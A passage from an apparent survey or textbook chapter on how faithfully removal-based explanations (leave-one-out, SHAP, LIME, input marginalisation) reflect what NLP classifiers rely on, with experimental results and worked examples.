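The right-hand column covers texts that the detectors had classified correctly. On spliced documents, SHAP was clearly better than chance and LIME was not. In the deletion test, removing the tokens SHAP picked did no more damage than removing random ones, possibly because detectors treat missing words as a sign of human writing, since people accidentally leave words out more often than ChatGPT does. If so, removing any ten tokens might change the verdict. Schoenegger and colleagues raise this possibility as a weakness of deletion tests for this task.

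SHAP's advantage also varied. It scored 81% on one detector, compared with 64% for random, but on another it was level with LIME at about 63%. On the remaining detector, LIME scored 40%, below the random score of 48%.

In a separate check, they cut off the end of a document and had a language model write new endings until the detector changed its verdict. The beginning stayed the same, so a good explanation should attribute the new verdict mostly to the new ending. SHAP passed two versions of this check in 77% and 80% of cases, compared with 59% and 60% for LIME and about 50% for random scores. A similar test would suit sentence-removal scores, because both texts are complete and the researcher knows which sentences changed the verdict.

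### Removing sentences from classroom transcripts

Most of these experiments deleted words, but in *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) deleted whole sentences from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. Their models rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in fifteen-minute segments on a scale from 1 to 7. For smaller fine-tuned models, such as BERT, the researchers explained the ratings with SHAP scores for each sentence. They asked large language models to list the ten sentences that had influenced the rating most. They then removed the ten sentences one after another and had the same model rate the segment again after each removal.

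They report the average change per removal. Each removal starts where the previous one ended, so ten times this average is the total change after all ten removals. This total is the comprehensiveness of the selection, measured in rating points.

| Model | Explanation | Total change, selected sentences | Total change, random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
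| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | Its own list | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own list | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | Its own list | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In every model, removing the selected sentences lowered the rating more than removing random sentences of similar length. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the language models' own lists. The table alone does not support this, since the largest change came from Qwen's list and the rows compare different models. Their better evidence is that removing the language models' choices from the fine-tuned models' input changed the ratings much less than removing SHAP's choices. On average, the two kinds of explanation shared only one or two of their ten sentences.

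The test suits SHAP particularly well here because deleting a sentence removes one of the vectors that SHAP scored. The fine-tuned models encode each sentence separately before combining them, so the other encodings stay the same. A leave-one-sentence-out ranking, which the study did not include, would have matched the test even more closely and produced the largest possible fall at the first removal.

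Even in the best case, the rating changes by only a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Part of the reason may be that the totals are signed. Removing an example of poor feedback should raise the rating, which cancels out some of the falls. There was also little in the models' ratings to explain. The fine-tuned models were off by 0.96 to 1.00 points on average, no better than giving every lesson the same middling rating, which was off by 0.96. DeBERTa's ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points across all the lessons, so removing any set of sentences was unlikely to change them much.

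## Is a document with a sentence cut out a fair test of the model?

Deleting sentence 2 of the film review lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.35, but part of that drop may come from the model responding erratically to an out-of-distribution input, a text unlike those in its training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's output on such an input as extrapolation, and point out that every method that alters the input assumes the model still behaves well on the altered text.

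The error could go in either direction. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, note that networks tend to assign lower probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, which would make unimportant text look important. In other experiments, some networks still assigned high probabilities when hardly any text was left, which would hide the importance of the text that was cut.

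### Confident answers to meaningless text

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. It repeatedly removes the word with the lowest leave-one-out score (approximated from gradients to save time), rescoring the remaining words after each removal, for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. If leave-one-out scores identify the words the prediction depends on, those words should be the ones left at the end.

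The reduced inputs were often meaningless. One model read a passage about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues tried this on questions about a passage (SQuAD), questions about a picture (VQA), and pairs of sentences in which the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. Crowd workers then attempted the same tasks. The last two columns show the effect of a remedy described below.

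| Task | Words left | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text | Words left after remedy | Human accuracy after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 5.0 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 | 2.2 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 2.2 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 1.5 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 2.2 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 2.9 | 51.9 |

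People became much less accurate on most of these tasks, while the models' answers stayed the same by design and their confidence fell little or not at all. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' behavior to overconfidence. Ordinary training never rewards a network for having low confidence on nonsensical inputs, so it doesn't learn to lower its confidence on them.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" attributes some odd results to the model rather than to the leave-one-out method. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the word "Broncos" had the lowest importance, although the passage mentions two teams and nobody could answer without it. The low score was accurate because the model was ignoring the team's name. A harder problem is that the scores are unstable. In another question, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from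 the most important word to the least important. Removal scores describe how the model responds to small changes in the full text, and the ranking may be quite different once anything else is missing.

The remedy was extra training that rewarded the model for spreading its probability evenly across the labels on reduced texts. Accuracy on complete texts barely changed, and the reduced texts became longer and easier for people to understand. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

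These experiments show that a model's confidence can be a poor guide when only one or two words of the input are left, but removing one sentence from a document does much less damage.

### What people expect a score to reflect

Hooker and colleagues, who proposed ROAR, argued that when a model does worse on altered inputs, we cannot tell whether the cause is lost information or the strangeness of the input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this argument is too weak. They say the cause of the drop is clear for a particular trained model, because only the text changed. A model that had learned to handle shortened texts might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

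People expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data about which text counts as evidence. Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the model's output on an unfamiliar input also depends on its random initial weights and its designers' technical choices, because training didn't cover such inputs. They call such an explanation socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

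One thought experiment uses a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To score the word "excellent", a researcher replaces it with a mask symbol and subtracts the new output from the old. The symbol never appeared during this training, so the classifier's response to it is more or less arbitrary. Suppose two copies, trained from different random starting points, both give "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive. If one gives the mask 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the removal scores are 0.48 and 0.08, although both copies learned the same thing about the word.

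Hase and colleagues then compared five removal operators on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with ten random starting points for each. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from short film reviews and SNLI pairs. They attributed differences in accuracy to the operators because every operator removed the same tokens.

Hiding tokens from the network's attention mechanism and replacing them with a mask symbol lowered accuracy the least. Deleting tokens lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than the best operator, and setting their vectors to zero by up to 10.5 points more. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best operator, although it should produce the most natural text. Perhaps the new words introduced misleading evidence, in which case accuracy depends on more than how strange the input is.

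A better solution, they argue, is to make shortened texts familiar. In what they call counterfactual training, the model sees each training text twice, once complete and once with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden, with the same label both times. This raised accuracy on shortened texts by as much as 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. It also changed the results of deletion tests. These are the comprehensiveness scores of LIME's explanations, in percentage points:

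| Dataset | Ordinary model | After counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 |

Hase and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the ordinary models' erratic responses had inflated the measure. That probably explains part of the difference. But the training also taught the models to predict the label from fragments, so they may have become less dependent on any one piece of text.

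Feng and colleagues trained their models to predict with low confidence when little text remains, while Hase and colleagues trained theirs to keep predicting the original label. An important sentence would probably get a larger score with the first kind of training than with the second. Both methods also replace the model, so neither helps explain a classifier that is already in use.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) analyzes theoretically how poor calibration biases explanations that alter the input, and treats good calibration as a precondition for them. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, for example. The standard correction for poor calibration may not be enough. It rescales all of a model's confidences in the same way, and Feng and colleagues doubt that this reduces overconfidence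 on particular inputs. With two classes, it would also leave the importance ranking of a document's sentences unchanged, as switching to log-odds does.

### Whole sentences and scattered words

Most of this evidence comes from removing scattered words, which breaks the grammar of the remaining text. Rychener and colleagues imagine a classifier that classifies every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer if there is no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice." would make the verb look like strong evidence of a positive review, even though this quirk doesn't affect how the classifier handles real reviews. Deleting a whole sentence leaves the other sentences grammatical.

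To test whether this makes a difference, they took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and made two altered versions of each, one with a random sentence removed and one with the same number of words removed from random places. They used BERT to turn every original and altered passage into a vector, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the original vectors and each altered set. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. The distance was 8.6 for word removal and 4.1 for sentence removal. Both versions lost the same number of words, so the difference comes from where the words were removed.

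A distance of 4.1 is still well above zero. Some of it is probably harmless, because a passage with less content should have a somewhat different vector. Without knowing the distance between two sets of untouched passages, we can't tell how much of the remaining shift is abnormal.

In a second experiment, they trained a detector to distinguish original from altered texts using only the vectors. The altered texts were missing either five words or one sentence. Missing sentences were harder to detect, even though the average sentence in the Wikipedia passages has about 27 words, roughly five times as much text. With vectors from BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, the detector did little better than guessing on missing sentences, whether the texts came from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, Reddit comments or newspaper articles.

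RoBERTa was the exception, since its vectors still showed that a sentence was missing, though less clearly than they showed missing words. Rychener and colleagues conclude that normal accuracy can be expected on texts with a sentence removed, but the RoBERTa result makes this conclusion too general. They also note that words may be better units than sentences for tweets, and paragraphs may be better for long documents whose sentences depend heavily on one another.

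Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, tested a concern close to Hase and colleagues' worry about random starting points. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their starting points, explained the same texts with SHAP, and compared the top 25% of words or sentences in the two explanations. With BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical in 53% of cases, but the top words never were.

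For all four types of model, sentences had a higher median overlap than words on film reviews and medical abstracts, but words had the higher overlap on Wikipedia articles, where the task was to recognise promotional writing. So sentence-level explanations are often less sensitive to the starting point, but not on every task.

Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model with one whose upper layers had random weights. A good method should give different explanations for the two. With BERT on film reviews, the top sentences had nothing in common in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for words. Much of this difference could arise because a review has fewer sentences than words. In a review of eight sentences, the top 25% is two sentences, and two random pairs have no sentence in common 54% of the time. Two random selections of 25% of the words in a long review would almost always share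 some. This can't explain the 53% of identical selections in the first test, because two random pairs from eight sentences match only 4% of the time.

SHAP's explanations also varied less from run to run when the units were sentences. This advantage doesn't apply to a plain removal score, which involves no random sampling.

In the same study, crowd workers labelled film reviews and Wikipedia articles with no highlighting, with important words highlighted, or with important sentences highlighted.

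| Highlighting | Film reviews, accuracy | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 | 2,292 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,047 |

People were more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks, but neither difference met the study's corrected threshold for statistical significance. On film reviews, people did best with no highlighting. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlighting helps only when the task is difficult.

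### What a missing sentence still disturbs

A triage note might read, "Dr Osei examined the patient on Monday. She found no fracture. However, the pain got worse overnight." If we delete the first sentence, "She" no longer has a clear referent and could be the patient. If we delete the second, "However" contrasts the pain with the examination instead of the reassuring result. In both cases the remaining sentences are grammatical, but the deletion also changes how one of them reads.

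*DECOR* (2024), a benchmark for finding incoherent sentences in English learners' writing, has a category for this kind of fault, in which a sentence is about someone or something that the earlier text has not introduced or has left ambiguous. Classifiers built on language models may well react to such faults, because there is evidence that language models link mentions of the same entity across long documents. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) cites this evidence and describes an experiment that breaks the links by replacing names with pronouns. The extra pronouns might themselves disturb a model, so the experiment includes a control text that also has them but keeps the long-range links. A similar control for a removal score would be to delete another sentence of about the same length that nothing later in the text refers to.

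Cutting a sentence also shortens the document. This hardly matters for film reviews, which vary widely in length, but it could matter for standard forms, or for a model that has learned to associate length with a label. Santosh and colleagues thought a model of human rights cases was likely enough to learn this association that they trained theirs to ignore length.

If a document is longer than the model's input limit, deleting a sentence can also add new text to the input. For example, if a BERT classifier takes only the first 512 tokens, deleting a 30-token sentence near the start adds the 30 tokens that were just past the cutoff. The removal score then reflects the effect of the added text as well as that of the deleted sentence.

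Some researchers hide part of the text without shifting the rest. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks the model's attention to the chosen tokens. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) replace the chosen passages with the same number of blank tokens. They also subtract the average effect of hiding the same number of passages at random. This removes disturbances that a gap causes anywhere in the text, but not those specific to the chosen passage, such as a pronoun left without its noun.

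### Replacing the text instead of deleting it

Another response to the objection is to put something plausible in the gap. Input marginalisation, the method Kim and colleagues proposed, asks BERT which words could fill the position, runs the classifier with each of them, and averages the results according to how likely BERT considers each word. In probabilities, the score of word i is

s_i = f(x) − Σ_w p(w | the rest of the text) · f(x with w in place of word i)

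Kim and colleagues make the comparison in log-odds. They ignore words with a likelihood below 0.00001 because running the classifier on all 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary would take too long.

In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, a surprisingly large effect for a comma. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 there, so it has little effect on the average.

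Kim and colleagues took 700 sentences from film reviews, replaced up to 20% of the words in order of importance with words suggested by BERT, and measured the model's average remaining confidence, where lower is better. Input marginalisation scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for scores based on padding. It also gave much smaller scores than padding did to words that annotators had labelled neutral. Kim and colleagues did not compare it with deleting the word and closing the gap.

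*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compared input marginalisation with plain deletion using six measures and three datasets: SST (film reviews), e-SNLI and MultiRC. Not every measure was applied to every dataset. The table gives the results for film reviews, with a 10% cut for the two ROAR tests.

| Measure | Better result | Replacement by BERT | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as important words are deleted | Lower | 0.473 | 0.424 |
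| Confidence as BERT replaces important words | Lower | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| ROAR, words deleted: accuracy after retraining | Lower | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| ROAR, words replaced: accuracy after retraining | Lower | 77.4% | 76.8% |
| Overlap with human highlights (Jaccard) | Higher | 0.238 | 0.276 |
| Scores that change sign when the classifier's last layer is randomised | Higher | 62.3% | 71.4% |

In the first two rows, and also on e-SNLI, the method that uses the same removal operator as the test does best. Kim and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on a test that was biased towards their own method. Pham and colleagues warn that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can be biased in the same way.

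The other measures did not support replacement. Pham and colleagues ran six ROAR comparisons on film reviews, with cuts of 10%, 20% and 30%, and only one showed a statistically significant difference, which favoured deletion (p = 0.037). With six comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. Deletion agreed better with human highlights on all three datasets, but that is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. The results therefore do not show that deletion is more faithful than replacement, though they do show that nobody had good evidence that replacement is more faithful.

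Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the method itself. Suppose BERT gives the original word a likelihood of q. The average then consists of q times the original output plus (1 − q) times the average output for all the other words, which we can call g. The score becomes

f(x) − [q · f(x) + (1 − q) · g] = (1 − q) · (f(x) − g)

A word's score can never be greater than 1 − q, where q is the likelihood the language model gives that word. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, so the word's score cannot exceed 0.0003, even if the classifier depends on the word completely. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times, the score stayed near zero each time. Highly predictable words are common. BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, and its average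 likelihood for these correct guesses was above 0.8.

The aim here is to find out what the classifier used, and it may have used the word "hot" without ever inferring it from "balloons". A low score for "hot" would be reasonable if the aim were instead to measure how much information the word adds, because the rest of the sentence already implies it.

Pham and colleagues measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost on altered texts to find out why texts that read more naturally had not helped. LIME removes about half of the words at a time.

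| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Many tokens deleted (LIME) | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one token lowers performance by 1 to 5 points, so replacing the token instead can recover little. On e-SNLI, replacement lowers performance as much as deletion, which suggests that the loss comes mostly from the missing information. However, these are averages, and a classifier's probability can change for the wrong reasons even when its label stays the same.

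The many deletions that LIME makes cause a drop of 16 to 26 points. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps left by these deletions, the explanations did slightly but consistently better in three versions of ROAR, though they matched human highlights no better. Pham and colleagues suggest that replacement may be more useful for phrases than for single words.

### From one word to a whole sentence

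Deleting a whole sentence falls between these two cases, and how close it is to each depends on the document. One token is about 5% of an average film review in Pham and colleagues' data and 0.3% of a MultiRC text. A sentence is about a fifth of one of Rychener and colleagues' Wikipedia passages. In the invented review, sentence 2 has 20 of the 33 words, so deleting it removes a larger share of the text than LIME usually does. In a court judgment with 200 sentences, one sentence is usually a tiny part. The kind of deletion also matters, because deleting a sentence leaves the grammar of the others intact, while LIME's scattered deletions break it.

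The flaw in input marginalisation also changes with the size of the unit. A language model will rarely reproduce an entire sentence word for word, but it may write a paraphrase. If half of the replacements are paraphrases that have the same effect on the classifier as the original sentence, the score will be half what it would be without them.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Thought Anchors*, which studies the written reasoning of a language model solving mathematics problems. To score a sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and compared the final answers with those it reached when the sentence was present. Many of the new continuations could begin with nearly the same sentence, so they counted only those that began with a sufficiently different one. Pham and colleagues had considered a similar correction for single words but rejected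 it, because every alternative may be implausible once the original word is excluded. A sentence usually has more plausible alternatives than a word.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time, which is closer to an ordinary removal score. They recognised that this might cause out-of-distribution behaviour, so they compared the results with those from the rewritten continuations. The two sets of scores correlated positively in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because rewriting gives noisy results and captures indirect effects that blocking attention does not. The correlation is still too weak to show that one method can replace the other.

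*Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) reports that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with continuations the model wrote itself. The study also counts how many rewrites it takes to remove a sentence's content, because the model may make the same point again later. Content deleted from a fixed document does not come back in this way. There is also no natural source of replacement sentences, since the classifier did not write the document. A second model has to supply them, and as Sarpong and Commey point out, someone must then check that model too.

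In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show how much the choice between deleting and replacing words can matter when most of a text is missing. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They then counted how often the explanation preserved the prediction better than random selections of the same size. For attention-based explanations of one small Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, this happened 86% of the time with deletion but only 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, the figures for the same model were 71% with deletion and 92% with replacement. They suggest that deletion damages long reviews more because so little text is left. Across seven models and four datasets, switching between deletion and replacement reversed the conclusion about attention in 5 of 28 cases.

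They recommend reporting both operators and treating a disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The same check can be applied to removal scores, and it takes little compute on a short document. For the film review, a researcher could delete sentence 2, mask it, and replace it with each of several sentences that a language model wrote without seeing it. If sentence 2 scores highest every time, its rank probably isn't caused by one particular way of removing text. If another sentence takes its place, the researcher should not present either as the model's main evidence without saying how the text was removed.

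## What does removing one sentence at a time miss?

Deleting, masking or replacing a sentence leaves the rest of the document in place. If another sentence makes the same point, the prediction may not change, even if it depended on that point.

### Redundant and joint evidence

In an invented triage note, sentence A is "Her blood pressure is 68/40" and sentence B is "She has been having a seizure for five minutes." The classifier gives "immediate care" a probability of 0.95 if the note includes at least one of these sentences and 0.10 if it includes neither. A and B are redundant evidence because either one alone is enough to produce the 0.95.

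Suppose a fact-checking model assesses the claim "*The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1965." Sentence A is now "*The Endless River* is a studio album by Pink Floyd" and sentence B is "Pink Floyd were founded in 1965." The model gives "supported" a probability of 0.95 if it has both sentences and 0.10 otherwise. A and B are joint evidence because neither affects this probability without the other.

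| | Triage note (redundant) | Fact check (joint) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Output with A only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Output with B only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Output with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Removal score of each sentence | 0 | 0.85 |
| Sum of the removal scores | 0 | 1.70 |
| Shapley value of each sentence | 0.425 | 0.425 |

In the triage note, the two sentences that decided the case both have removal scores of 0. If deleting "Her sister is very worried" lowered the probability by 0.02, that sentence would outrank them. In the fact check, the method rightly selects both sentences, but their scores add up to twice the 0.85 that they contribute together. A reader could mistake them for two strong, independent reasons, although neither sentence has an effect without the other.

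Shapley values correct the sum. To calculate one, we imagine adding the sentences to an empty document one by one, in every possible order, and average the change in output when sentence i arrives:

φ_i = average over all orders of [f(i and the sentences before it) − f(the sentences before it)]

Two sentences can be added in two orders, and the Shapley value averages a sentence's effect over both. In the triage note, A raises the probability by 0.85 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added after B, so its Shapley value is 0.425. In the fact check, A raises it by 0 if added first and by 0.85 if added after B, so its value is again 0.425. B has the same value as A in both examples, so the two values sum to 0.85 in each.

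Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that meets three conditions, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) set out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Two sentences that always have the same effect must get the same value, and a sentence that never has any effect must get zero. If we add the outputs of two models together, each sentence's value for the combined model must be the sum of its values for the two models.

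The division hides the structure, however. Someone who saw only the two values of 0.425 couldn't tell whether deleting A would change nothing or overturn the prediction. A measure of interaction does distinguish the two cases:

interaction = f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

The interaction between the two sentences is −0.85 for the triage note and +0.85 for the fact check. It would be 0 if each sentence had the same effect with or without the other. Calculating it requires one more run of the classifier, with both sentences removed.

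Some evidence looks redundant only because probabilities saturate. In an example from Delaunay, removing one of two clinical warning signs lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Switching to log-odds solves that problem but doesn't help with the invented triage note, where the output is exactly the same with one sentence as with two.

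### Reasoning problems with known proofs

We rarely know which sentences in a real document are redundant. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa to judge whether a statement followed from an artificial text of about 19 facts and rules in simple English, such as "The lion is red" and "Red things are young." Anything unprovable counted as false. A program generated the texts and recorded every possible proof, so the researchers knew which sentences were redundant.

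The team took 5,904 provable statements and removed each sentence of the text in turn, which produced 113,978 shortened texts. They called a sentence critical if every proof of the statement used it. Removing a critical sentence should change the answer to "false", and it did 81% of the time. When they removed any other sentence, the answer stayed "true" more than 99% of the time. For each statement, they compared the sentences whose removal changed the answer with the critical ones. Precision averaged 98.7%, recall 86.9% and F1 92.4%.

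These are good results, and the missing recall doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the method. When the model still answers "true" without a sentence that every proof requires, the unchanged answer accurately shows that the model did not rely on that sentence.

But the definition of "critical" excludes redundant evidence from the test. Suppose a text contains "Anne is kind", "Anne is young", "Kind people are nice" and "Young people are nice." There are two proofs that Anne is nice, and they share no sentences. Removing any one sentence leaves one proof intact, so no sentence is critical and an empty explanation would get a perfect score. If we add "Nice people are happy" and ask whether Anne is happy, the new rule is the only critical sentence. Leave-one-out would present that rule as the whole explanation and omit the facts about Anne.

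Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) report in *multiPRover* that up to 13% of the examples in these datasets have more than one proof. Of those with four proofs, about 75% have at least one step that all four share. Leave-one-out could find the sentences in that step, but not the sentences that differ between proofs.

Negation causes a further problem, which led Clark and colleagues to leave it out of the removal test. One of their other texts describes a circuit, in roughly these words:

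- The circuit has a switch.
- The switch is on.
- A circuit with a switch that is on is complete.
- A circuit without a switch is also complete.

The proof that the circuit is complete uses the first three sentences. If we delete "The circuit has a switch", nothing left in the text proves that it has one, so under the task's rules it has no switch. The last sentence then proves that the circuit is complete. The answer stays "true" because the deletion created a new proof, even though the only original proof needed the deleted sentence. A classifier of medical notes could behave similarly if it had learned to treat an unmentioned symptom as absent.

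Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PROVER*, object to leave-one-out because it fails with negation and because a list of critical sentences doesn't show how they fit together. Their model gives a proof with each answer by selecting facts and rules and then the links between them. The proof was exactly right for 87% of test questions, but for only 65% of those that needed the longest chains of reasoning. They also applied leave-one-out to their model's answers on the texts without negation, and it identified exactly the right set of critical sentences in 78.1% of cases, compared with 74.5% for the model Clark and colleagues trained.

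A correct proof shows why the statement is true, but not necessarily how the model reached its answer. In this model, separate components produce the answer and the proof, and the team trained the proof components on correct proofs.

### Missing evidence that models do not notice

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether fact-checking models can detect when part of the evidence is missing. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and only claims that all three had classified correctly with the full evidence. They removed either a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as part of a date. Three people judged whether the remaining evidence was enough and, if it was, whether the missing text had been irrelevant or repeated elsewhere.

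The table covers 1,000 cases in which all three models kept their verdict after the removal. FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC are fact-checking datasets based on Wikipedia.

| Text removed | Irrelevant | Repeated elsewhere | Remaining evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, FEVER (200 cases) | 61 | 20 | 119 |
| Sentence, HoVer (200 cases) | 32 | 12 | 156 |
| Phrase, all three datasets (600 cases) | 431 | 14 | 155 |
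| Total | 524 | 46 | 430 |

In 430 of the cases, people considered the remaining evidence insufficient, but every model gave the same verdict as before. The problem was worst on HoVer, whose claims require facts from two to four sentences in different articles. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models are poor at combining sentences.

When whole sentences were removed, repetition explains only 32 of the 400 unchanged verdicts. In 275, the remaining evidence was no longer sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to patterns in the claims or to facts they had learned before this training. In the invented fact check, a model that already associated Pink Floyd with 1965 might not need sentence B. Sentence B would then be redundant because of information in the model rather than in the document, so removing sentences in pairs would not reveal the redundancy.

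The researchers selected the cases by how the models responded, so the 430 is not an error rate for all removals. The predicted probability can also fall without changing the verdict, and a removal score would measure that fall. The texts contained only evidence that annotators had picked out, so they probably had less repetition than ordinary documents, where a FEVER claim may have two alternative evidence sentences.

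A changed verdict was much more informative than an unchanged one. In another 1,000 cases, all three models switched to "not enough information" (or "not supported" on HoVer, where that label includes missing information), and people agreed in 972 of them. The reasoning experiment showed the same asymmetry, with high precision and lower recall. A sentence probably mattered if removing it overturns the prediction, but an unchanged prediction has several possible explanations.

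Extra training on texts with missing evidence helped models recognise whether the evidence was sufficient. On HoVer, it raised BERT's F1 on this task from 58% to 75%. The problem persists in larger models, though. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites research by Joren and colleagues in which large models tended to answer rather than abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

### The 2026 audit of decision models

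Delaunay's audit compares leave-one-out with the coalition methods LIME and KernelSHAP on current classifiers. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. The main comparison covers 100 inputs to the smallest decision model, drawn from e-SNLI sentence pairs and artificial triage notes. The model answered both a three-way question and a yes/no question about each type of text. All the scores were for words or parts of words, not whole sentences.

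| Task | Comprehensiveness: leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Sufficiency: leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three-way | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.260 |
| e-SNLI, yes/no | 0.466 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.203 |
| Triage, three-way | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.059 | −0.022 | −0.065 |
| Triage, yes/no | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.013 | −0.096 | −0.108 |

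The coalition methods had higher (better) comprehensiveness than leave-one-out on every task. They also did better on deletion curves, which track the probability as words are removed in order of importance. A smaller area under the curve is better, and on three-way e-SNLI it was 0.320 for leave-one-out and 0.197 for KernelSHAP.

Delaunay also describes the advantage as consistent for sufficiency, where lower is better, but the table doesn't support this. On e-SNLI, LIME did worse than leave-one-out and KernelSHAP was only slightly better. Leave-one-out also did best on e-SNLI in the test that adds words to an empty text in order of importance. It agreed best with human-annotated evidence too, with 59% precision on three-way e-SNLI, compared with 57% for KernelSHAP.

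Masking instead of deleting lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness and raised that of a random ranking on all four tasks. On three-way e-SNLI, KernelSHAP fell from 0.658 to 0.584, while the random ranking rose from 0.195 to 0.297. This suggests that the mask disturbs the model wherever it appears, which makes good and bad explanations harder to tell apart. The coalition methods still had higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out on every task.

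The gap might be smaller when removing whole sentences rather than single words. Several words in a phrase such as "seizing continuously for over five minutes" suggest an emergency, so deleting one word leaves the others, while deleting the sentence removes them all. But sentence removal would still miss redundancy between sentences. In one note, a seizure and very low blood pressure each justified immediate care. Deleting "seizing" lowered the probability by 0.20, but no other word scored above 0.05.

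Delaunay also instructed the models to follow planted rules, so the correct explanation was known. Under these rules, a routine note was to be classed as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". For a rule with two code words, the test counted how many of them were among the two highest-scoring words. Rules with one or three code words were tested the same way. Each row below combines 22 to 28 tests on four models that followed the rule.

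| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Either of two | 71% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Any of three | 64% | 57% | 100% | 41% |
| Both of two | 100% | 98% | 100% | 23% |

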